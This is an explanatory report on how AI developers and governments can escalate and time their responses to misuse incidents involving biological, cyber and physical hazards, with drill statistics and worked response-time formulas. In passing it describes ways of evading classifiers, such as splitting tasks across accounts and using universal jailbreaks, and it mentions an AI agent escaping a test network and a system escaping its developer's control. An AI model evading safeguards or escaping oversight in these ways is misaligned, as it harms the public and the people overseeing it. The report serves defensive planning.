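| Condition for restoring service | The user has shown a legitimate purpose, and staff have fixed any gap in the filter | Staff have replaced the keys, closed the route and tested the monitors | Engineers have inspected the machine and its commands, and any regulator that suspended it agrees |

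### Biological hazards

Nobody can take back a released answer, so the first check for biological misuse has to happen before the text leaves the server. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, describes classifiers that can do this, including some that can check an answer while the main model is still writing it. Depending on how serious the request looks, the developer may block or alter the answer, end the session, send the conversation to a human reviewer or, in severe cases, report it to the police.

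The human reviewer mostly decides what happens to the account and to later requests. At Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, for example, authorized employees review flagged material when the classifier isn't confident enough or the context is complicated. The Frontier Model Forum considers human review better at ambiguous cases, but says it is "inherently slow", is hard to scale and raises privacy concerns.

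Many biology cases are ambiguous. A vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker may ask the same question about how a pathogen behaves, and an ordinary security analyst may not know which answer would be dangerous. Developers can do part of the review in advance by checking the identity and purpose of researchers who want a less restricted model. Reviewers then see fewer innocent cases, but verified accounts become more valuable to steal.

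In a biological case, a review that finds a missed answer a day later can still be useful. Someone who has advice but no weapon may have to obtain equipment and materials, wait for deliveries and do laboratory work that often fails. This can take weeks or longer, which gives the developer time to preserve its records, identify the user and contact the authorities. In the hospital-supplier case, a day's delay would have given the attacker a day inside the network. Waiting a day in a biological case is safe only if the user is starting from nothing, and a reviewer can rarely be sure of that. Suspending the account also doesn't stop other people from using a design that the user has already circulated widely.

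DNA synthesis companies provide a separate checkpoint. People who want to turn a genetic design into an organism often need to buy made-to-order DNA, and many sellers screen orders in roughly this sequence:

1. Software compares the ordered sequence with sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins.
2. If it finds a match, the seller holds the order and a specialist checks whether the match means anything, since harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous relatives.
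3. If the concern remains, the seller checks who the customer is, where they work and what they want the DNA for, and may ask their institution to confirm it.
4. The seller ships the order if the explanation holds up and refuses it if it doesn't. US government guidance advises sellers to contact the FBI about orders they can't resolve.

The seller can take several days over this check because the customer hasn't received anything yet. Unlike in a chat, a slow human decision can still prevent the release. The check helps only if the seller screens orders and the software flags the order.

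The seller normally hasn't seen the customer's conversations with a model, and the developer doesn't learn about the order. A person whose account the developer suspended on Monday could therefore place an order on Tuesday with a company that has no reason to be suspicious. A referral to the police could connect the suspension to the order, so a biological drill should continue at least until someone makes an actual phone call to a person playing the police officer.

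Some weapons can be made without ordering synthetic DNA, so the DNA checkpoint does not catch them. Ricin, for example, is a poison that occurs naturally in castor beans. Stopping an attacker who wants it depends more on the developer's filter and the police.

The only recent figures on police referrals concern violence in general. OpenAI reported making more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, pointed out that the company gave no baseline. Without knowing how many cases its staff considered or what the police did next, we can't tell from this figure whether the system is careful or misses many cases.

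According to TecnoAndroid's *ChatGPT, stretta sui contenuti violenti e tutele per i minori*, an Italian report on the same announcement, OpenAI consults mental-health and behavioural experts on delicate cases. If recent chats contain signs of possible violence, ChatGPT may answer even innocent-looking questions more cautiously. In more serious cases it can end the conversation, and repeated episodes can lead to a temporary suspension. An escalation ladder for biological misuse could copy the early steps, but suspension shouldn't require repeated episodes, since one complete answer may be enough to enable harm.

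The referral step can fail even when detection works. Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly apologized for not alerting police to alarming chat logs connected with the Tumbler Ridge shooting earlier in 2026. A biological escalation ladder has the same weak point, because someone has to judge whether a conversation is serious enough to justify giving a customer's private messages to the police. That person needs a written threshold and permission to act on it. The Frontier Model Forum says developers can establish internal thresholds for contacting government agencies, but it does not propose any.

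Restoring access after a suspected weapons project also needs a better test than the passage of time, because the end of a suspension doesn't show whether the user had a legitimate purpose. Business Today's *ChatGPT can suspend accounts over CSAM requests* describes OpenAI's procedure for a different kind of misuse, requests for sexual images of children. The user can appeal against a temporary suspension, but the appeal doesn't restore access automatically. When the suspension ends, the user can sign in again unless another restriction applies.

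That procedure also covers only personal accounts in certain ChatGPT modes, leaving out business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A company writing an escalation ladder for biological hazards should check whether its own procedure has similar gaps, because a university laboratory is more likely than a teenager to have both a business account and the equipment to use a dangerous answer.

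### Cyber hazards

In the hospital-supplier case, the engineer disabled the account 25 minutes after the alert. The staff were quick, but a model trying one password a second would have made another 1,500 attempts in that time. A person can't understand an alert and act on it within a second, so the first stop has to be automatic to prevent much of the damage, even though some innocent customers will lose access without human review.

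The automatic stop can be narrow enough to make mistakes tolerable. It might freeze one session and its keys but leave the customer's data and other work alone. An analyst then decides whether to suspend the account. If the customer is a security firm testing a client's network with permission, the firm loses perhaps half an hour. A rule that closed whole accounts would be much harder to defend, and staff would soon come under pressure to weaken it.

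Automatic rules can miss slow attacks. O'Brien and colleagues warn that attackers can space their actions so far apart that no burst stands out. The Frontier Model Forum adds that attackers can get past some classifiers by dividing a task into harmless-looking pieces or spreading it across accounts. Analysts still have to search old records for slow campaigns, and a drill should include a campaign of this kind.

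Suspending the account is only the first step, because the attacker may also have a second key to the model, a stolen password for the supplier's network and a program already running there. The developer can revoke the key, but only the supplier can change its own password and disconnect the infected machine. The developer therefore has to warn the supplier as part of containment, without waiting for the final report. When one of the developer's own agents has escaped a test, the developer also has to isolate the test network, or the agent may resume through the same connection.

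*From Crisis to Control* (Neilon, 2024) describes a hypothetical attack in which a hostile group uses a frontier model for phishing, flooding websites with traffic or manipulating industrial control systems. In this scenario, the developer immediately coordinates with industry partners and government bodies such as CISA, the US cyber agency. It then blocks the attackers if it can identify them. Otherwise, it may admit only approved users, limit how often they can use the model and restrict the model's riskier abilities.

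Following that order literally would be dangerous. A call to CISA at 08:01 would help other potential victims, but the attack would continue during the call, so the session should already be frozen by then. Coordination matters more for later attacks, because an attacker who loses access to one model can move to another company's. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend telling other developers what the attackers did, perhaps through a member-run centre like those banks already use to exchange warnings about cyberattacks.

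The legal duty to inform the government may also fall on someone other than the developer. Neilon cites an American law, CIRCIA, which requires operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA. If the developer assumes the victim has reported an attack, but the victim hasn't noticed it yet, nobody informs the government.

Before restoring service, the developer should show that the old route no longer works. *Deployment corrections* describes a scenario in which people use a leaked model to write prompts that defeat another company's filters. That company gets a copy of the leaked model, trains its own defences against it, tests the result and only then restores service. In the hospital-supplier case, the equivalent would be to replay the original attack harmlessly and check whether the monitor now fires in minutes. Readmitting the customer is a separate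 decision, and a deliberate attacker shouldn't get the account back just because the monitor has improved.

### Physical hazards

When a machine endangers someone, the person beside it should be able to stop it without calling anyone first. Factories put emergency-stop buttons within reach for this reason. A local stop also works when the network has failed or an attacker controls the remote commands.

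Safety standards for machinery distinguish three kinds of stop, and the right one depends on what the machine is doing. The first removes power at once. The second brings the machine to a controlled halt and then removes power. The third halts the machine but leaves the power on so the motors can hold a position.

| Machine | What can happen if the power or connection simply goes | A safer response |
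| --- | --- | --- |
| Robot arm holding a heavy part | The arm drops the part | Lower the part, lock the joints, then cut the power |
| Driverless car on a motorway | The car stops in a live lane | Slow down and leave the traffic, if the way is clear |
| Drone over a crowd | The drone falls | Fly to a clear area and land |
| Pump or chemical doser at a water plant | Pressure falls, or untreated water reaches homes | Switch to local manual control and keep the process within limits |

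Even a carefully chosen safe state can hurt someone in circumstances the engineers didn't foresee. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. California later suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and Cruise halted its driverless cars nationwide. This was an accident, not misuse, but the response went through the upper steps of an escalation ladder for physical hazards, from one vehicle to a fleet suspension and a regulator's decision. The incident shows why a drill should check that the area is clear before a machine moves to its safe state.

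A lost connection also needs a planned response. A drone that lands whenever it loses contact is safer than one that keeps flying, but anyone who jams the signal can force it down. Organizers of a physical drill should therefore cut the connection on purpose, at an awkward place and time, under conditions where nobody can get hurt.

Remote disabling creates a similar problem. A company that can stop every vehicle in a city with one command can respond to a bad software update within minutes, but someone who steals access to that command can block the city's roads. A sensible rule would let one person stop a single vehicle and require two people to stop the whole fleet. The second person would need to be on call already, because an hour spent finding them would make the emergency stop useless.

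Almost all of this engineering assumes that the people in charge of the machine want it to be safe, and few procedures cover deliberate misuse. A person who sets out to hurt someone with a drone can ignore the stop button, remove the manufacturer's limits and run an openly released model with no connection to its developer. Suspending a fleet doesn't stop a machine whose owner has removed it from the fleet. The police may be the first outsiders able to intervene, and they may not know how to make that particular machine safe.

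AI developers have published little that would help with incidents involving robots, vehicles or drones. The Frontier Model Forum's account of safeguards concentrates on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information, cyberattacks, and autonomous AI behaviour, and has no separate category for these machines. Its general advice still applies, such as limiting what a model can control and requiring human approval for risky actions. But it doesn't list whom to call, or in what order, when a customer has turned a machine against people.

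### When an incident leaves the company's hands

A government has to take over when the developer lacks the powers or information to contain the incident. Current reporting laws mostly require companies to tell an agency what happened. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes giving that agency an active role, based on American practice in aviation, nuclear power and dangerous biological research.

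Under this proposal, a developer releasing a frontier model would first have to argue in writing that it doesn't pose an unacceptable threat to national security. Any later event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident. The developer would notify the agency within 24 hours of discovering it, and the agency could coordinate an emergency containment. Afterwards the agency could investigate the model and require all relevant developers to improve their security.

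Ortega's definition covers near misses that current laws often would not. If a developer had claimed that its model couldn't help an amateur attack a network, evidence that it had helped one try would be reportable even if the attack failed. The weakness is that the developer writes the claims, and it is hard to show that evidence weakens a vague claim.

The top step on the ladder is an international response. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, April 2026) provides a framework for deciding when an incident has reached that step. Assessors work through eight criteria in order to reach one of three outcomes: escalation, which mobilizes an international response; an alert, which shares information or offers support; or no international action.

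| Criterion | What the assessors decide |
| --- | --- |
| AI involvement | Did an AI system help cause the incident? If not, the process ends |
| Scope | Does the incident fall in an excluded area, such as military use? |
| Immediate triggers | Has the incident met a condition that calls for escalation before anyone confirms harm? |
| Pattern | Should they judge this incident alone or together with related ones? |
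| Severity | How bad is the harm on a five-level scale? |
| Spread | Does containing it take coordination across borders? |
| Irreversibility | Will permanent harm have effects beyond the country where it happened? |
| Near miss | Did the incident reveal a weakness that other developers or countries share? If so, they send an alert |

Three situations trigger immediate escalation: an AI system has given expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; someone has stolen the weights of a model that would greatly assist misuse; or a system has escaped its developer's control. Gomez and Machado explain in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* that there is little time to intervene in these cases and that no single organization can see the whole course of events. A developer may know that its model gave out a recipe for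 a weapon but have no way to learn whether anyone used it. A rule that required confirmed harm would therefore delay escalation until people had already been hurt.

Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten publicly documented incidents. Five warranted escalation, two warranted an alert and three required no action. One of the five was a cyber-espionage campaign in which a Chinese-linked group used Anthropic's Claude Code against critical infrastructure in several countries. An exposed database at an AI agent platform, which contained about 1.5 million access tokens, warranted an alert as a near miss.

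An alleged ricin plot in India fell into the no-action group because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part and the accused already knew some toxicology. That result follows the rules, but it is in tension with the warning against waiting for confirmed harm. The first criterion can cause a similar delay, since proving that a model helped may require chat records in another country. Assessors can record how confident they are about AI's role, but in this case that did not keep the plot out of the no-action group.

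The framework also assigned no action to a case in which OpenAI allegedly failed to alert the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting. The model was a possible source of warning but had not helped cause the attack. A company's own escalation ladder has to cover such cases even though the international one does not.

Gomez and colleagues left intent out of the criteria because investigators can rarely establish it in the first hours, and because international health rules apply to an outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate. The framework is therefore equally usable for misuse and for unauthorized agent action, and officials can start using it before they know which one they face.

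Ten cases is a small sample, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might judge the cases differently. They recommend exercises with a wider range of participants. Their framework also does not specify which institution would receive the escalation or what it could order. Building a new institution during an emergency would be a poor plan, since the case studies in Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggest that crisis governance works best when it can use existing institutions, expertise and monitoring.

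### A water plant at two in the morning

A hypothetical attack on a water plant triggers all three escalation ladders at once. The plant uses a developer's model as a maintenance assistant, and the developer lists the plant as an essential customer. The attacker is also one of the developer's customers.

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 02:00 | The attacker's model starts trying passwords on the plant's remote-access system |
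| 02:06 | It gets in, changes the dose of a treatment chemical and steals the key to the plant's maintenance assistant |
| 02:07 | The developer's automatic rule freezes the attacker's session |
| 02:09 | A filter blocks a question about contaminating the same plant's water, sent from a second account |
| 02:15 | The security analyst opens the cyber alert, while the blocked question waits for a biology reviewer |
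| 02:25 | The analyst phones the plant |
| 02:30 | The plant operator switches dosing to manual control, corrects the dose and then disconnects outside access |
| 02:45 | The operator calls the health authority and starts testing the water |

The cyber escalation ladder is triggered on time, and the developer could report that it froze the session within seven minutes. But the wrong dose continues for another 23 minutes because the altered setting remains in the plant's control system, where only the plant operator can correct it. After the freeze, the developer's most important step for protecting the public is therefore the phone call at 02:25, which comes late because the analyst investigated first. Under a better ladder, someone would call the plant as soon as the rule fired and warn that the alert might be false.

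A standard cyber procedure would isolate the plant's network immediately. If the operator did that before taking manual control, staff might be unable to monitor remote pumps and tanks while the plant was still delivering the wrong dose. The operator therefore has to follow the order of steps in the physical escalation ladder, even though the incident began as a cyberattack.

If the developer restricts the model to customers on the essential-customer list, the attacker can still use it with the stolen key, because the plant's account is on the list. If the developer suspends that account, the plant loses its maintenance assistant during the emergency. Suspending the account is acceptable only if the plant has a fallback and the night shift has practised using it.

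A reviewer who sees only one blocked biological question from an unknown account might suspend the account and move on. If the same plant is also under attack, the question is a reason to call the health authority at once and to test the water for more than the treatment chemical. The developer needs a rule that joins alerts about the same target into one incident, with one person in charge of it. Otherwise, staff may not connect the two alerts until the morning meeting.

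Nobody in this case can command everyone else. The developer controls the model, the operator controls the plant, and the health authority decides what to tell the public about the water. CISA or its equivalent can warn other utilities. The plant and the developer also have separate conditions for restoring service. The plant can return to automatic control once engineers have checked its settings against a trusted copy, replaced the stolen passwords and seen clean test results. The developer can reconnect the maintenance assistant once it has issued a new key and searched for other accounts belonging to the attacker. Neither should take the other's restart as proof that its own system is safe.

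Under the criteria of Gomez and colleagues, the attack involves AI but probably meets none of the immediate triggers, since the filter withheld the biological answer and the model was following its user's instructions. If the operator corrects the dose before anyone falls ill, the attack would probably lead to an alert, because other countries may run the same remote-access system. The assessment would change if plants in three countries reported altered doses on the same night, since assessors would judge the incidents together and stopping the attack would take cooperation across borders. Each plant would still see only its own faulty doser, so escalation depends on the developer noticing that the sessions are connected and telling someone outside the company.

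## How to derive a response-time target and check that it is met

In the water-plant case, the wrong chemical dose ran for 24 minutes. That response is fast enough if treated water takes six hours to reach the first tap, but much too slow if it takes ten minutes. A response-time target therefore has to be worked out backwards from when the harm would occur. The evidence for doing this with AI incidents is theoretical and consists of arithmetic, formulas borrowed from older safety engineering, and one simulation.

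### The time budget

The basic condition is an inequality:

time to detect + time to triage + time to decide + time to act ≤ time from onset to serious harm − safety margin

Acting includes confirming that the activity can't resume. In the hospital-supplier case, detection took 360 minutes, triage 15, the decision 7 and the action 8. If the attacker needed four hours to reach patient records, the alert fired two hours too late.

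The security writer Winn Schwartau states the condition as P > D + R, meaning that protection must hold longer than detection and response take combined. In his example of a robbery at a jewellery shop with no protection, detection and the police response take 121 seconds, so the robbers have about two minutes. A window that took three minutes to break would satisfy the inequality even if the police took just as long to respond.

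Safeguards on an AI model can likewise give the developer time to respond, but only if the developer notices the attack. A US military handbook on physical security, *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A*, starts the timeline when the guards first detect the intruder, so a wall the intruder climbs before that point gives them no extra time. Similarly, a filter that takes an attacker a week to defeat gives the developer that week to respond only if it reports the failed attempts.

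The handbook's target is a total delay equal to the guards' response time, which leaves no safety margin. Nuclear regulators are more cautious. *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*, written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, covers steps that plant staff must take by hand during a fire. Reviewers compare the time available with the time staff need to diagnose the problem and carry out the step. The plant also needs extra time for conditions its demonstrations leave out, such as smoke, a locked door, a stiff valve or a slower crew.

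An expert exercise for the NRC suggested a margin of a factor of 2, so that a step taking 30 minutes in a demonstration would need 60 minutes available. The NRC offers this as an illustration and doesn't require it. Applied to AI, it gives a simple rule:

longest acceptable time to detect = time to serious harm − 2 × response time measured in drills

If harm would occur in four hours and the response takes 30 minutes, the monitor has to fire within three hours. The developer in the hospital-supplier case would miss that deadline by three hours, however well its staff performed.

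A target must also specify when the clock starts. The NRC counts available time from the cue for operators to act, so its comparison covers only what happens after the alarm. A reviewer of a draft about manual operator actions asked of one limit, "Less than 30 minutes from what?" (NRC, 2008). The same question applies to OpenAI's two 30-minute targets, which leave out the time before a monitor flags anything.

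### Why a target needs a percentile

An average response time can hide slow responses that allow serious harm. Suppose a team contains 18 incidents in 10 minutes each and two in 110 minutes each, for an average of 20 minutes. If serious harm takes 30 minutes to occur, the team meets an average target of 20 minutes but responds too late in one incident out of ten.

Fire services use percentiles for this reason. The City of Fort Lauderdale's *Response Times and Statistics* explains that a 90th percentile of eight and a half minutes means crews arrived within that time in 90 cases out of 100. The U.S. Fire Administration's *Structure Fire Response Times* (2006) reports that crews generally reached burning buildings in under 5 minutes half the time, but that the 90th percentile was close to 11 minutes. Someone who planned around the typical response would be unprepared for a large share of fires.

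A single target can include time limits at more than one percentile. The District of Columbia Fire and EMS Department gives limits of 64 seconds for processing at least 90% of alarms and 106 seconds for at least 95%. The second limit stops a service from neglecting its slowest cases once it has met the first.

It is tempting to set a 95th-percentile limit for each stage and add the limits together, but percentiles don't generally add up. Records in Fort Lauderdale Fire Rescue's *Community Risk and Standards of Cover* show this for 27 moderate-risk fires in 2015:

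| Stage | 90th percentile |
| --- | --- |
| Processing the call | 1 min 3 s |
| Getting the crew out of the station | 2 min 17 s |
| Travelling | 4 min 35 s |
| Sum of the three | 7 min 55 s |
| Whole response, as recorded | 6 min 44 s |

The sum is 71 seconds too high because the calls that took longest to process were mostly not those with the longest drives. If the same calls had been slowest at every stage, the percentiles would have added up exactly.

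The error can also go the other way, which is more dangerous. Suppose detection, triage, decision and action normally take 5 minutes each, but each has an independent 4% chance of taking an hour, perhaps because a phone is on silent. The 95th percentile of every stage is 5 minutes, so the four percentiles add up to 20 minutes. But the chance that at least one stage takes an hour is 1 − 0.96⁴, or about 15%, and the 95th percentile of the whole response is 75 minutes. All four teams could meet their 5-minute targets while the company missed its 20-minute target by 55 minutes.

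The safe approach is to time the whole response in every drill and calculate the percentile from those totals. The times for each stage are still useful for finding the cause of a delay.

### Deriving a physical target

Factories have a precise method for turning a hazard into a time limit. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the international standard numbered ISO 13855, sets how far a safeguard must be from the danger it protects people from. One common safeguard is a light curtain, a row of beams that stops the machine when a hand interrupts one of them. The older form of the calculation is:

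S = K × T + C

S is the separation distance, K is the speed at which a person approaches, T is the total time the system takes to stop, and C is an allowance for how far a hand can reach before the curtain detects it. Datalogic's *Photoelectric Devices for Safety*, a manufacturer's catalogue, gives K as 2,000 millimetres per second for a fine-resolution curtain, and C as 8 × (d − 14), where d is the size in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects.

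Take a curtain with a resolution of 30 millimetres that reacts in 0.03 seconds, on a press that needs another 0.12 seconds to stop. C is 8 × 16, or 128 millimetres, and T is 0.15 seconds. The curtain must therefore be at least 2,000 × 0.15 + 128 = 428 millimetres from the press.

To get a response-time target, an engineer solves the equation for T:

T = (S − C) ÷ K

If the factory only has room to put the curtain 300 millimetres away, T can be at most (300 − 128) ÷ 2,000, or 0.086 seconds. The curtain takes 0.03 seconds to react, and the press can't stop in the remaining 0.056. The factory could buy a better brake or a curtain that detects objects of 14 millimetres. The finer detection would reduce C to zero and raise the limit on T to 0.15 seconds, which the existing press can meet if the new curtain reacts as quickly as the old one.

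IBF Solutions' *New edition of standards for safeguards* explains that the 2024 edition replaces C with two terms, one for how far a person can reach past the safeguard and one for factors such as measurement error and brake wear. For two-hand controls without a cover, the allowance rose from 250 to 550 millimetres. At an approach speed of 1,600 millimetres per second, this shortens the permitted stopping time by almost 0.19 seconds if the controls stay where they are.

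The standard defines a component's response time as a maximum. When engineers measure T, they take the highest of ten measurements, according to Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*. A safeguard based on the average would not protect people when the machine responded more slowly than average.

The 1,600 figure is the standard's walking speed. At that speed, if the only safeguard were an analyst who took 30 minutes to stop a robot, the barrier would have to be about 2.9 kilometres away. So the robot's own controls have to protect anyone standing next to it, though people can still decide whether to suspend a fleet.

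For mobile machines, the 2024 edition adds the distance the machine travels. Suppose a delivery robot moves at 1.5 metres per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes to a halt in one second. It covers 0.15 metres before braking and 0.75 metres while braking. A pedestrian walking towards it covers 1.76 metres in the same 1.1 seconds, so the robot needs at least 2.66 metres of separation before any allowances are added.

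Deliberate misuse breaks some of the assumptions behind these numbers. ISO excludes running, jumping and falling from its approach speeds, and its calculation does not help if an attacker has disabled the sensor. Someone who wants a robot to hit people may also remove its speed limit. A developer planning for misuse should therefore use the highest speed the motors can reach rather than the limit normally set in software.

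### Deriving a cyber target

A cyber response-time target depends on measurements of past attacks, because no physical law fixes how long a network intruder needs. Most published figures come from companies that sell detection and response services. These companies see many real intrusions, but mainly at organizations that hired them, and they benefit commercially if customers believe attackers are getting faster.

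CrowdStrike (2026), one of these vendors, measures breakout time, the time between an intruder's first access and their move to another system. For criminal groups in 2025, the average was 29 minutes, which CrowdStrike calls a 65% increase in speed over 2024, and the fastest case took 27 seconds. SecurityBrief's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026) describes an intrusion in which the attacker began copying data out within four minutes of getting in. Four minutes is also how long the analyst in the hospital-supplier case took to open the alert.

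Another vendor report, Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), gives a narrower measure, the median time between the first break-in and the hand-off to a second criminal group. It fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the groups that break in increasingly install the second group's tools during the initial infection. The 22 seconds does not include the time the second group then needs to take over a whole network.

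A company needs one response-time target for intruders who move within minutes and another for those who stay for weeks. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, found that the median time intruders remained undetected rose from 11 days to 14, largely because of long-running espionage and North Korean IT workers who had obtained jobs under false pretences. Its findings draw on more than 500,000 hours of incident investigations in 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026).

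A target for the fast intruder could use the 29-minute average as the time to serious harm. Allowing 5 minutes for detection leaves 24 minutes. Halving that to leave a margin gives staff 12 minutes to contain the attack in drills, perhaps 6 for triage, 2 for the decision and 4 for the action. The staff in the hospital-supplier case took 30 minutes, so they would have missed this target even if the monitor had fired instantly.

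But 29 minutes is an average, so many intrusions are faster. To stop 95% of attacks in time, a company needs to know the breakout time that only the fastest 5% of attackers beat, which it can't work out from an average and one extreme case. No human response-time target would help against a 27-second breakout. The 12-minute target should therefore apply to what people do after an automatic rule has frozen the session.

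An AI developer's starting point for timing an attack also differs from the vendors'. CrowdStrike starts counting when the intruder gets into the victim's network, but a developer may see its model probing that network before then, which gives it extra time to respond. But the developer usually can't see the victim's network, so it may not know when the intruder has got in. The 29-minute figure is therefore not a measured deadline for AI developers.

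### Deriving a biological target

No comparable measurements exist for biological misuse, so a target has to come from a model of how an attempt would unfold. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) provides one. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is below a stated threshold. The paper's example concerns a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm if its safeguards failed.

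The developer first pays a red team to try to get past the safeguards, and records how long each member takes to obtain answers to a set of dangerous requests. For each ban a member would have received, the developer adds a time penalty based on a separate test of how hard it is to get a new account. It doesn't ban the accounts because the team would then spend its time opening new ones. The result is a curve showing how much effort it takes to obtain a given number of answers.

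The next step converts effort into expected harm. The annual risk with an assistant available is:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of attempts per year, D is the expected damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to keep trying. The integral averages the chance of success over these people. Safeguards shift p(t) to the right. Someone who would have had a certain chance of success after r requests to an unprotected assistant now reaches the same chance only after the additional time needed to get r answers past the safeguards. The developer's contribution to the risk, which Clymer and colleagues call uplift, is R with the protected assistant minus R with no assistant.

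In a simplified example with invented figures, ten people start an attempt each year. With an unprotected assistant, an attempt cannot succeed before day 60 and has a 10% chance of success from then on. Five of the ten would persist that long, giving 0.5 expected successes a year. Safeguards add 40 days of work, and only one person would persist for 100 days, so expected successes fall to 0.1 a year. If 0.02 successes a year would happen without any assistant, the uplift with safeguards is 0.08 successes a year, multiplied by D.

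Suppose someone publishes a universal jailbreak, a method that gets the assistant to answer any dangerous question. The safeguards stop adding time, and the uplift climbs towards 0.48, six times as high as before. The rise takes time, which gives the developer a chance to respond, because someone who starts on the day of publication still has 60 days of work to do. The only early successes come from people who were already partway through.

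Clymer and colleagues simulated this many times with their own example figures, and the risk took three months after the jailbreak to cross the threshold. Their hypothetical developer promises to correct its deployment within one month of identifying a rising risk, by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access. That is fast enough if the developer discovers the problem within two months of the jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues recommend that the red team keep searching social media and black markets for new jailbreaks throughout the deployment, as real users would.

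Neither figure is a recommendation for real companies. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month period arbitrary and describe their model as a toy with highly uncertain inputs. The method is the useful part, because a developer can change an input and see how much more or less time it would have to respond.

The most important assumption here is that a published jailbreak doesn't change how many people try or when they start. I doubt this would hold for a widely advertised jailbreak. If the jailbreak tripled the number of attempts, the risk could cross the threshold well before three months, and the developer's month might be too long.

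The model also works only for slow threats. It defines an attempt as more than two weeks of work by a novice with less than $30,000. If a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within a few days, a one-month response would be too slow, and Clymer and colleagues leave such cases as an open question. Even for slow threats, the one-month limit applies to repairing safeguards across the whole service and does not justify letting a suspicious account continue for a month.

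In a footnote, Clymer and colleagues recommend that, before release, developers practise responding, including through "drills", so that they can be confident of acting within the planned time. Without such practice, only the developer's written procedures support the one-month promise in the safety case.

### Stopping before the facts are certain

All these targets count the minutes staff spend working out whether an alert is real. They can save some of those minutes by stopping first and investigating afterwards. This is worthwhile when:

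probability of real harm × harm avoided by stopping now > cost of stopping

The harm avoided is only the harm that would happen while staff investigate, since they would stop a confirmed attack anyway.

Suppose an analyst thinks an alert has a 10% chance of being a real attack and needs half an hour to be sure. A real attack would do $100,000 of damage in that time, and freezing the customer's session for half an hour would cost $1,000. The analyst should freeze the session, because the expected damage avoided is $10,000, which is more than the cost. Freezing is worthwhile at any probability above 1%, which is the $1,000 cost divided by the $100,000 of damage a real attack would do.

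If the only available stop were a shutdown of the whole service, costing $500,000, it wouldn't be worthwhile even if the analyst were certain. This is a strong argument for building narrow stops, because a company that can only shut down everything will rationally hesitate to do so.

The same calculation shows the interruption cost implied by a company's rule on how certain analysts must be before they act. If they may freeze a session only when they are 90% sure, the company is behaving as if half an hour of interruption cost $90,000. The managers who wrote the rule may not be willing to defend that figure.

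The main objection is that a 1% threshold produces many false stops. At the threshold itself, 99 out of 100 stops affect someone innocent. Customers complain, and staff learn that most alerts are false. Clymer and colleagues similarly warn that overly conservative risk evaluations could end up "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily.

The rule still holds, but this objection adds to the cost of stopping. Suppose there are 1,000 stops a year at the 1% threshold, ten of them for real attacks. After months of false alarms, staff start dismissing a fifth of alerts without reading them and miss two real attacks, each of which causes $2 million of damage. That adds $4 million a year, or $4,000 per stop, which brings the true cost of a stop to about $5,000 and raises the threshold from 1% to 5%. The analyst with a 10% alert should still freeze the session, but an analyst with a 2% alert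 should keep investigating.

A company can reduce that hidden drawback by letting software make the narrow, reversible stops and release them quickly, so people handle fewer false alarms. It can also use seeded tests to check whether its staff have started ignoring alerts.

The rule becomes less useful for catastrophic harm. If stopping costs $1 million and could prevent $10 billion of damage, the threshold is a probability of one in 10,000. No analyst can tell from an alert whether the probability is one in 5,000 or one in 20,000. For the worst biological cases, a company should decide in advance which signals require a stop, rather than ask someone to estimate a tiny probability during an incident.

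### How many drills it takes

One successful drill is weak evidence that a company meets a target of 12 minutes in 95% of cases. The NRC calls an action feasible if staff can complete it within the available time, for example if they succeed once in three attempts. It calls an action reliable only if different crews can repeat it with a high success rate under somewhat varying conditions.

To show with 95% confidence that it meets its response-time target in at least 90% of cases, a company needs at least 29 drills, all within target. If its true rate were 90% and the drills were independent, the chance that all n drills succeed would be 0.9ⁿ. That is 5.2% for 28 drills and 4.7% for 29, so 29 is the smallest number that brings the chance below 5%. At a lower true rate, a perfect run of 29 would be even less likely.

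To claim that at least 95% of cases are within target, the company needs 59 successful drills in a row. If the true share were 95%, the chance of n successes in a row would be 0.95ⁿ, which is 5.1% for 58 drills and first falls below 5% at 59, where it is 4.9%. In general, n has to be at least ln(0.05) ÷ ln(q), where q is the share of cases the company wants to claim.

Allowing one failure raises the number of drills required to 46. At a true success rate of 90%, the chance of passing is 0.9ⁿ + n × 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹, where the second term is multiplied by n because the failure could happen in any of the n drills. This chance first falls below 5% when n is 46.

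| Failures allowed | Drills needed for "at least 90%" | Drills needed for "at least 95%" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 29 | 59 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 |

A company with one failure in 29 drills can claim only that it meets the target in about 85% of cases. It should also choose its row of the table in advance. If it plans to stop at 29 drills after a perfect run but continue to 46 after one failure, it gives itself two chances to pass. With a true rate of 90%, it would then pass about 7% of the time, so its confidence would be about 93% rather than the claimed 95%.

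A company that meets its target in 95% of cases has only a 23% chance of completing 29 drills without a miss, so failing the test doesn't prove that a company misses its target too often. To have a good chance of passing, it has to meet the target much more often than the rate it wants to demonstrate, or run more drills and allow for some misses.

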